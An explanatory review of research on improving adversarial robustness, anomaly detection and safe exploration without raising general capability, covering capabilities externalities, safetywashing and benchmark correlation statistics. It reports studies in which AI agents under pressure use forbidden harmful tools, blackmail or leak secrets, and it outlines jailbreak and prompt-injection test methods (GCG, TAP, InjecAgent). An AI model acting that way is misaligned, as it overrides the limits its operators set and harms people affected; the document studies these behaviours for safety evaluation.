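# Improving adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and safe exploration without raising general capability

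## What it means to improve safety without raising capability

Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and safe exploration are three goals of machine learning safety research. Each concerns behaviour that ordinary performance tests leave out. Some researchers hold that work on these goals can make a system safer without making it better at its ordinary tasks, and that safety research should aim for this. Whether they are right depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "without raising capability" means, because people use the phrase for at least four different claims.

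### The three goals

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. For example, an attacker can alter the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, but an image classifier labels it a truck. Attacks don't have to be invisible or involve images. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a malicious program only has to get past the malware detector, and doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program.

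Anomaly detection, which many papers call out-of-distribution detection, means flagging inputs unlike those the model was trained to handle. Suppose a classifier has learned ten breeds of dog and receives a photograph of a horse. It has no label for horses, so without a detector it will name a breed, possibly with high confidence. A detector scores each input, and if the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a person or falls back on a cautious default. The threshold matters because operators who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

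Safe exploration means keeping harmful actions rare while a reinforcement learning agent is still learning. Such an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for its actions and shifting towards those that brought higher rewards. A household robot that learns to clear a table this way may drop forty plates before it can grip one, and those plates stay broken even if its final behaviour is flawless. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to this in their agenda when they call for agents that prefer reversible actions, obey constraints and leave alone the parts of their surroundings whose value is unclear.

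### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define general capability by example, as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decision making in typical environments and its reasoning on typical problems. The word "typical" matters because of the no free lunch theorem, a result in learning theory which implies that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over every task that mathematics can define. Capability in that unlimited sense would not distinguish one model from another. For practical measurement they suggest stand-ins, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) or reward in Atari games. Whether a method has raised capability can therefore depend on which stand-ins researchers choose to measure.

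Their central comparison starts with model A, whose score on some safety metric a researcher wants to improve. Models B and C both score better, but B has the same general capability as A, while C has more. C's added capability, a side effect of the safety work, is a *capabilities externality*.

Suppose model A scores 60 on capability and 40 on safety, and ordinary models that score 70 on capability usually score 50 on safety. Model B scores 60 on capability and 50 on safety, while model C scores 70 and 50. Both are ten points safer than A, but the next ordinary model would have brought C's gain anyway. The *differential safety gain* is the part of a safety improvement beyond what the accompanying change in capability would predict. It is ten points for B and zero for C. If C had scored 55 on safety, its differential gain would be five, so a method can carry an externality and still do some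 good on this measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, which the 55-point version of C would do. They recommend that more cautious researchers meet a stricter standard of almost no externality, as B does.

Hendrycks and Mazeika discount C because more capability can make a system safer or more dangerous. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general body of data, raises accuracy and also helps with robustness and monitoring. An agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause accidents. But a more capable system can do more damage, whether a malicious user directs it or it escapes control. The same improvement can have both effects. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model that reasons better and so avoids more harmful answers, but may also become more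 skilled at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which a quick-witted and rigorous agent need not be honest or kind.

Proponents of this approach deny that capability is bad. Their argument assumes only that raising capability has an uncertain net effect on safety and that many other people are already doing it. If so, a safety researcher contributes most by making safety improvements that would not happen by default. Other safety researchers dispute the practical conclusion, arguing that a rule against raising capability as a side effect would exclude valuable work.

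### How the idea developed

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used capability mainly to choose research topics. They said they would concentrate on cases where they expected greater capability to decrease safety, or where a problem looked likely to get harder within the decade. This rule helps researchers choose a problem, but it doesn't help them test whether a finished method improves safety without raising capability.

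*X-Risk Analysis* proposed a test a year later, in which researchers should measure how much a method changes both its safety metric and proxies for general capability, and report both results. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated this with a plot of image classifiers' ImageNet accuracy against their anomaly detection performance. The two rise together among ordinary models, but the plot also shows that detection can improve without an increase in accuracy. One plot about one task is weak support for a rule meant to apply to a whole field.

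Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the test to safety benchmarks themselves. They scored dozens of models on a range of these benchmarks and found that scores on around half of them correlated closely with general capability. Of the three goals above, they examined only adversarial robustness. They left out anomaly detection because they thought it lacked well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks is an author of all three works and Mazeika of the two later ones, so agreement among the works is not independent confirmation.

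*Safetywashing*, a term modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement (C as B, in the terms above). Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its main questions leave out the information needed to answer them, which exposes prejudiced guesses. A companion set supplies that information and tests ordinary question answering. The researchers report that Google DeepMind and other developers have nonetheless cited good results on the companion set as evidence of safety. Safetywashing does not require an intent to deceive. People tend to treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety work, and grant applicants describe their work in terms that funders like. Companies under public pressure also have an obvious motive to safetywash.

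### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who says that a piece of work improves safety and not capability may mean any of the following:

1. A safety benchmark does not track capability across models.
2. A method makes a given model safer and leaves its capability unchanged.
3. The safety problem would not disappear if models simply became larger.
4. The method will not later help others to build more capable or more widely used systems.

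A finding that a safety benchmark does not track capability describes the benchmark and the models tested, not any safety method. The evidence is many models' scores on the safety benchmark and on a range of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues reduce each model's capability results to a single number, the *capability score*, and compute its rank correlation with the safety benchmark, the *capabilities correlation*. A low correlation does not make the benchmark a good one, since random scores would also produce a low correlation. The result can also go out of date. ANLI, a set of language questions that its makers selected to fool the strongest models of the time, may once have measured something separate from capability, but it no longer did among the models in the 2024 study.

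A claim about a method needs a narrower comparison of the same model with and without the method, on both the safety metric and the capability tests. Much work on anomaly detection already takes this form. In the 2022 series of posts *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author observe that most of it tries to get a better anomaly score from a fixed model, which largely rules out side effects on general capability.

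A benchmark that is useless for comparing models can still measure progress on a single model. The Brier score, which researchers use to assess calibration, averages the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcomes. A model is well calibrated when events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. The score also depends on accuracy, so ranking dozens of different classifiers by it largely repeats their ranking by accuracy. But if researchers adjust only the confidence of a fixed classifier and its answers stay the same, a better score mostly reflects better calibration. Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of holding the model fixed can protect such a metric for long, because developers will be under pressure to improve a popular metric by improving the model. They report that this happened in research on corrupted images. Conversely, even if a benchmark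 has no correlation with capability across models, a team may raise its score with a method that also raises capability, such as one that includes a month of extra pretraining.

To tell whether larger models would solve the problem without the safety method, researchers need to measure safety in conventionally trained models of increasing size or training compute, then extrapolate. A rank correlation is not enough because it ignores how much safety improves. Safety could improve slightly with every increase in size, giving a perfect correlation, and still be far too low at any size anyone will build. The answer therefore also depends on the slope and the level of safety considered acceptable.

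In the *Pragmatic AI Safety* post, Hendrycks and his co-author consider two separate questions for each research area: how much general progress would help with the problem, and how much progress on the problem would help general capability (its externalities). They judged that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness. They thought it helps anomaly detection somewhat, but that even extrapolating classifier accuracy to 100% would leave the problem far from solved. These are expert judgements from 2022, and later changes in how developers train models could overturn them. A method may pass every test on today's model and still be wasted effort if the next generation has the same property without it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to move away from problems that scale is likely to fix.

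No experiment on a method can show that nobody will later use it for something else. The only evidence is indirect, such as how similar techniques were later used and who else would want this one. Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for authors, includes an item on how the work could hasten general capabilities, and their own completed sheets describe several different ways. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, made image classifiers less accurate, but related research found that it improved language models, though Hendrycks and Mazeika regard this as a one-off and expect little further improvement. Outlier Exposure improves anomaly detectors by training them on a varied set of outliers, and better detection could conceivably help active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. For a study of moral behaviour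 in text adventure games, the researchers modified a widely used software library to make a language model generate text faster, which is also useful outside safety research.

Safety research could lead to wider use of AI systems without making them more capable. Ren and colleagues list, among arguments they call dubious, the view that driverless cars are not widely deployed because they lack robustness. If that view is even partly right, a defence that does not improve accuracy could still lead people to deploy more systems. An author can argue that such effects will be small or worth accepting, but cannot measure them in advance.

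### Not raising capability and not lowering it

Safety methods often make a model worse at its job, and this loss of general capability is called the *safety tax*. Adversarial training, again the standard example, lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with) and makes training take considerably more computation. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that most image classifiers in real use do without it for these reasons and because it is difficult to implement. They also warn that a method that greatly reduces capability may not survive commercial competition unless regulation requires it.

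Researchers therefore have good reason to show that a method does little harm to capability, and many papers stop there, reporting that clean accuracy held steady or even improved. This is evidence that the method does not lower capability, but not that it avoids raising it. If accuracy rises from 76% to 78%, researchers concerned with the safety tax can count the two extra points as a bonus. For Hendrycks and Mazeika, those points are an externality, and researchers have to work out how much of the safety gain they explain. A method that cuts accuracy from 76% to 60%, or makes a language model refuse every request, does not raise capability, but few people would want to use the resulting model.

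Showing that a method does not lower capability requires a lower limit on the change in capability, while showing that it does not raise capability requires an upper limit. A claim that capability is unchanged needs both limits, close enough together to rule out any difference that would matter, on more than one kind of task. A finding of "no significant difference" on a small test set does not establish either limit. For example, with 500 test images and a true accuracy of 76%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two percentage points, as large as the improvement in the example above.

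## Checking across many models whether a safety benchmark measures capability

Some benchmarks are a poor choice for testing a safety method because almost any more capable model does better on them. Ren and colleagues look for this problem by comparing many existing models. Their check needs no training, only test results and standard statistics, so anyone who publishes a safety benchmark can run it. It can mislead, especially when the models are few or closely related.

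### From a table of scores to one correlation

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run a set of models on several capability benchmarks and put the results in a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has mean 0 and variance 1, and none dominates merely because its scores are more spread out.
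3. Find the first principal component of the table. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to one and which spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. A model's weighted total is its capability score.
4. Run the same models on the safety benchmark and, if necessary, reverse the scale so that higher means safer. For example, attack success rate becomes the share of attacks that failed.
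5. Compute the Spearman correlation between capability scores and safety scores, which compares the models' ranks and ignores the distances between them. The result is the capabilities correlation.

The third step makes sense only if the capability benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. If twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would explain about a twelfth of the variance, or 8%. For Ren and colleagues' chat models, it explained 70.8%. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the analyst also has to check that better results give a higher score.

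Take five models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the most capable, and suppose their safety ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The differences between the two ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 (ignoring signs), and their squares add up to 4. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula for n models is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so they would report 80%. That looks high, but five models can line up in only 120 orders, and eight of those orders give 0.8 or more. A benchmark with no connection to capability would therefore do so about once in fifteen tries.

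The study analyzed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. The twelve capability benchmarks included MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). Capability scores for the chat models ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. These scores are meaningful only within the set of models analyzed, and adding or removing models changes them.

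Ren and colleagues decided what counts as a high correlation by looking at tests meant to measure the same thing. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low. As a cross-check, they correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used in training for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it.

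### Results for adversarial robustness

The six language tests of robustness gave very different answers.

| Test | What the model faces | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions selected to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% | no overall figure |
| AdvGLUE++ | Standard language questions with stronger changes | 45.8% | no overall figure |
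| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that an attacking language model reworded | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by a string that an algorithm optimised | −28.4% | −61.5% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. More capable chat models tended to do somewhat worse on the three jailbreak sets, but they did better on ANLI and AdvGLUE, about as reliably as on an ordinary capability test. AdvGLUE alters questions from GLUE, an older collection of language tasks. Scores on the unaltered questions already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so the alterations did not reduce the benchmark's correlation with capability.

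Image classifiers showed a similar split, with ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often misclassify, had a correlation of 97.9% with that score. Robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD) had a correlation of −41.8%. PGD is an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, here changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

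Correlations with capability also varied outside robustness. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. It was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows may follow capability more closely than tests of what it tends to do. Their main complaint is that plausible arguments about which safety topics are separate from capability had predicted the results badly, so they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

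### How the choice of metric creates a correlation

Calibration offers the clearest case, because simple algebra shows where the correlation comes from. The Brier score splits into two parts. Suppose a classifier gives a group of answers with confidence c, and a share a of them is right. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is (1 − c)² for the right answers and c² for the wrong ones, so its average is

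a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The term (c − a)² is calibration error, the gap between how often the classifier expects to be right and how often it is. The term a(1 − a), which statisticians call refinement, has nothing to do with whether the confidence is honest. Above 50% accuracy it shrinks as accuracy rises. (This version considers only the answer the classifier picked. The full Brier score averages over all the possible labels.)

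A classifier that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A classifier that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident by nine points, but its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the badly calibrated classifier gets a much better score on a metric that people use to assess calibration.

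Root mean square (RMS) calibration error avoids this by averaging only the calibration term and taking the square root. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with RMS calibration error. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The researchers reversed both metrics so that higher meant better calibrated. These correlations are with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score.

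They recommend RMS calibration error on this basis, and say that the choice of dataset made no significant difference. In their appendix, however, the correlation was 47.9% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and 38.6% on a set of medical questions. The PIQA figure is above their own 40% line. Removing the refinement term removes most of the connection with accuracy, but someone using the metric on a new dataset still has to measure the correlation that remains.

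### How much weight the robustness figures can bear

The ImageNet-A and PGD results come from different panels of models as well as different tests. The ImageNet-A result comes from 63 ordinary classifiers of many designs. For PGD, Ren and colleagues used 63 adversarially trained classifiers, and the list in their appendix also includes one ordinary network. Of those 64 entries, 52 belong to four network designs, most of them trained repeatedly with attacks of different strengths. Stronger attacks during training tend to make a classifier more robust and less accurate on clean images, so a negative correlation is roughly what we would expect from this panel. The correlation describes the trade-off within adversarial training, not how robustness changes as ordinary classifiers improve. Ordinary classifiers would be hard to rank on this test anyway, because an attack this strong leaves most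 of them with almost no correct answers.

The jailbreak figures have a different weakness, because Ren and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the model did not produce the harmful content, whether it refused or was unable to do the task. Their results for base models suggest that ability matters. When the researchers made the harmful requests directly, with no attack, the correlation for base models was −65.5%, close to the −61.5% for GCG. Base models have had no training in refusal, so the most likely explanation is that more capable ones are better at producing what somebody asks for. Among chat models, the correlation for direct requests was weaker, at −18.2%, but had the same sign. Some of the correlation in the jailbreak results may therefore have little to do with jailbreaks.

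Ren and colleagues suggest that static tests such as ANLI may be more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. But their three jailbreak sets were transfer attacks, which give every model the same prompts, prepared in advance. Prompts adapted to each model might produce a different ranking.

With only 26 models, the correlations are also imprecise. By a standard approximation that treats the models as independent, the 95% interval around ANLI's 81.5% runs from roughly 60% to 90%, so ANLI clearly correlates with capability. For GCG the interval runs from about −60% to +10%. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 39% or more, in either direction, one time in twenty. That is almost exactly the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, so a small correlation on this panel, positive or negative, usually can't be distinguished from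 zero.

The models were not independent. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, all from one developer, and anyone could download all 26. The researchers mostly left out closed models because the evaluation software needed probabilities that their developers do not expose. GPT-4o, which they added in an appendix, scored well above all the others, so even in 2024 the panel did not include the most capable systems.

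A strongly negative correlation with capability is as much of a warning as a strongly positive one for someone who wants a benchmark that is separate from capability. WMDP tests models on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and counts wrong answers as safe. Its biosecurity part had a correlation of −87.5%. Ren and colleagues reasonably say that such a benchmark is not prone to safetywashing, since nobody can pass off a capability gain as progress on it. But capability still predicts the ranking very well, only in reverse, and a method could improve the score by making the model worse at everything.

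Even benchmarks that share a safety label may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and compared how those with the same label rank models. Capability benchmarks that shared a label consistently agreed, but benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. The study does not treat this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since refusal or bias may cover several unrelated behaviours. But a buyer or regulator cannot infer from a low capabilities correlation which kind of safety a benchmark measures, if any. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue that their designers have largely overlooked established safety engineering methods for modelling and measuring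 risk.

These correlations also don't show what a particular method does. A defence could raise a model's AdvGLUE score without changing its capability, despite the 65.5% correlation between the two. The study left out anomaly detection, so its results are no guide to that area.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four of these benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks that take several steps. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The researchers measured capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level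 science questions.

Their firmest finding is about R-Judge's headline metric, F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time, and a fraction p of the records really is unsafe. It catches all of them, so its recall is 1, and a fraction p of its verdicts is correct, so its precision is p. Then

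F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p).

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records were unsafe, so p is about 0.527 and labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Although o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, its F1 was only 0.012 higher than the constant answer's. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers on unsafe records and the share on harmless records, so the constant answer scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

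Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1, +0.71 for balanced accuracy, +0.40 for recall, and +0.16 for specificity (the share of harmless records that a model clears), all calculated from the same verdicts. By Ren and colleagues' standard, R-Judge would count as a measure of capability if scored by F1, but as a measure of something separate if scored by specificity.

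Specificity would also have failed if Wang and colleagues had stopped at their first nine models, where its correlation with MMLU was +0.85. Similarly, when they compared two safety benchmarks on seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that refused harmful tasks also raised more false alarms. On 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as two unrelated rankings of seven models would. Resampling the test questions barely changed the order of the models, so the problem was mainly too few models rather than too few questions.

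Even 18 models were too few to show whether the benchmark measures capability, since leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

A low score for harm can again reflect a lack of skill. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, yet it judged only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge to be safe. Refusal explains part of the AgentHarm ranking, because a separate measure of how often each model refused correlated with it at 0.69. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found that 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they catalogued measured safety alone, so an incapable agent may look careful on them.

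Wang and colleagues then added newer models and also compared capability with whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and with how well it withstood three published jailbreak templates. For blackmail and leaking, the correlation with capability went from −0.44 on 21 models to −0.16 on 40, and was +0.07 among the 19 new models alone. For jailbreaks, it went from +0.08 on 21 models to +0.34 on 41. Both changes are uncertain enough to be consistent with no change.

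The jailbreak figure of +0.34 is positive, whereas the three in Ren and colleagues' study are negative. The models are newer, and the prompts and capability measure are different, but neither study shows which of these differences matters. Li, Fung and colleagues list several early reports that more capable agents are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave, though they did not verify them. Testing whether robustness improves with scale requires experiments that vary size or computation directly. There is not yet a general answer to whether more capable language models are safer, even against jailbreaks alone.

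Correlations within single developers' models vary even more.

| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

With four models, a perfect correlation of −1.00 has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random, so any single row is weak evidence. But the pattern is what we would expect if safety depended largely on how each developer trains its models. In that case, a correlation across the whole panel would depend on how many of each developer's models it includes. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the developer is the cause, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and may miss differences in the ability to act as an agent.

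The researchers ran each model once on each benchmark and planned later stages of the audit after seeing earlier results, so they describe all of the analyses as exploratory. These limits don't affect the calculation about F1, which follows from the metric's definition.

### Designing a test to keep capability out

Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, as RMS calibration error does by dropping the refinement term. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for harmful behaviour by agents by measuring a model's propensity, meaning what it would do with a dangerous capability, whether or not it has that capability today.

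Each scenario gives the agent a task and two simulated tools that can complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain its consequences. The agent also learns that both tools achieve the same result. Whenever it calls the safe tool, the simulation returns an error attributed to a fault elsewhere in the system. A series of up to twelve messages then puts the agent under growing pressure, for instance with a closer deadline, heavier financial losses or a threat to replace it. The benchmark has 979 basic scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). Combining each with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 scenarios in all. A model's PropensityScore is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four areas.

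Under pressure, the models' average propensity to use harmful tools was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 79.0%. Without pressure, most models scored low, with o3 at about 2.2%, although Qwen 3 8B scored 57.8%. When asked, nearly all the models agreed that the harmful tools were unsafe. Sehwag and colleagues report little connection between general capability and propensity, which fits the idea that tests of behaviour can be less correlated with capability than tests of knowledge are.

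The design removes most of the need for skill, but probably not all of it. The harmful tool takes no inputs, while the safe one requires the agent to collect information with other tools first, so a less capable agent will find the harmful one easier to use. The result also depends on small choices in the setup, such as tool names. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but left their function and the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, so a correlation with capability measured under one naming scheme may not hold under the other. Because the safe tool never works, the score covers only how agents behave when the safe tool has failed, which is a much narrower situation than ordinary use.

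### Checks on the panel and the metric

Researchers should consider panel size first, because a small panel can make any other check meaningless. With seven models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will reach about 0.79, positive or negative, once in twenty tries. The figure falls to about 0.47 with 18 models and 0.20 with 100. A report of a capabilities correlation should therefore give the number of models and an interval for the correlation. Recomputing the correlation on random subsets of the panel also helps. Researchers should fix the list of models before they see any results, because they may be tempted to stop adding models once the correlation looks interesting.

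The number of developers matters as much as the number of models. Researchers can leave out each developer in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds. For Ren and colleagues' chat models, the Qwen family is the obvious one to leave out. Researchers can also calculate an interval by resampling whole developers instead of single models. Wang and colleagues did this for the strongest association they found, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for capability. The correlation was +0.72 on 19 models, but with only eight developers the interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97. For image classifier benchmarks, the same precaution applies to network designs and training methods.

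To check the metric, researchers should first work out what a model would score by always giving the same answer or by refusing everything. They should then compute the correlation with capability separately for each part of the metric, such as recall and specificity, and report them all. If failing at a task counts as safe, they should also give the models harmless tasks of similar difficulty to find out which models could have done the harmful ones.

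The comparison also needs a rule for scoring invalid answers. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output for only 116 of 300 items. It resisted the attack in 32% of those, but its score over all 300 would be 12% if invalid answers counted as successful attacks and 74% if they counted as safe. More capable models gave valid answers more often (a correlation of +0.55), so counting invalid answers as safe raises weaker models' scores most and lowers the capabilities correlation.

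## Comparing one model before and after a safety method is applied

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend judging a safety method by measuring a model's safety and capability with and without it. They don't specify how to design the experiment, and different designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method.

### Setting up the comparison

A full test has five steps.

1. Fix the base model, the ordinary training data and the amount of computation, both for training and for answering.
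2. Choose a safety metric and a varied set of capability tests.
3. State in advance how large a change in capability would matter, upwards and downwards.
4. Run both versions on the same items, with the same settings and the same scoring.
5. Report what the safety gain cost in false alarms, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and running time.

The capability tests should vary in answer format as well as subject. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small language models on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. One of the models, Qwen-4B, improved from 78% to 87% on ARC. But one of its saved versions answered open-ended questions mostly with single characters, which multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed. A score can also rise because training has made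 the model familiar with a type of test, as *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes. If the safety training data resemble one of the capability tests, a higher score on that test is weak evidence of greater capability.

Lowering an anomaly detector's threshold makes it catch more anomalies, so researchers should compare both versions at the same false alarm rate. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs will raise about 53 false alarms for every real detection. For language models, the equivalent check is how often each version refuses harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) sorts the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal.

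Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that designers are more likely to include safety features that are cheap, so a method's running cost matters. Extra computation can also make the comparison unfair. If a defence uses a second model call to check each answer, the undefended model should get a second call too, which might improve its answers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed much of this procedure. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method had one GPU and about half an hour of training, and the agents wrote up each method before seeing its results. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of three capability tests was entirely below the base model's. This rule checks only for a loss of capability (a safety tax) and sets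 no limit on gains. It is also lenient, since a model with 76% accuracy on 1,000 questions could lose two points and still pass.

### Why the control needs training too

Chen and colleagues measured improvement against the model before its further training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement any further training would have produced. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe how even training on harmless data can remove a model's safety training. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the training setup changed the safety score. The proper control is therefore a copy of the base model given the same further training without the safety component.

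Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. They then applied SafeLoRA, a published safety method that compares each change LoRA made to the model with the direction in which alignment training had moved it. If the two differ too much, SafeLoRA projects the change onto that direction. To measure harmfulness, they asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and recorded the share of answers that Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labelled unsafe.

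These are their results for two models trained on GSM8K, the school mathematics set:

| Model | Measure | Untrained base | LoRA alone | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | Accuracy | 57.7% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-4B | Harmful answers | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama-1B | Accuracy | 9.7% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama-1B | Harmful answers | 9.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% |

SafeLoRA's safety method accounts for only about 1.5 points of the 20-point drop in Qwen-4B's harmful answers relative to the base model, because LoRA alone cut them by 18.5 points. For Llama-1B, even the direction of the capability change depends on the control. Accuracy with SafeLoRA is 23 points higher than the base model's, which suggests a large capabilities externality, but three points lower than with LoRA alone, which suggests a safety tax.

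The control also has to train for as long as the treated model. In these experiments harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and fell later. A control stopped after one pass would tend to look worse than it would have at the end, and the safety method would get undeserved credit. The table is only an approximation to this ideal, because it uses the most accurate saved version of each model, and these may come from different points in training. (Picking SafeLoRA's safest version would lower Qwen-4B's figure to 6.6%, but then the two columns would follow different rules.)

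A result on one base model may not carry over to another. On the mathematics task, SafeLoRA made both Llama models safer but less accurate. Qwen-8B trained on science questions, however, was both less accurate and more harmful with SafeLoRA than without it.

### How large a change the test can rule out

Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers run a control and a treated model on the same 1,000 capability items. The treated model gets 38 items wrong that the control got right, and gets 30 right that the control got wrong. On the other 932 they agree. The change in accuracy is (30 − 38)/1,000, or −0.8 points. For n items, its standard error is

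√[((gains + losses)/n − change²) / n],

with the change written as a fraction. Here that is √[(0.068 − 0.000064)/1,000], or about 0.82 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −2.4 to +0.8 points. The result is compatible with a loss of more than two points and with a small gain.

With 10,000 items and the same rates of gain and loss, the interval shrinks to about −1.3 to −0.3. This rules out a rise in capability but still allows a loss of more than one point. The method counts as "preserving capability" if the researchers allowed a loss of 1.5 points but not if they allowed only one, so they have to set the limit before they see the result.

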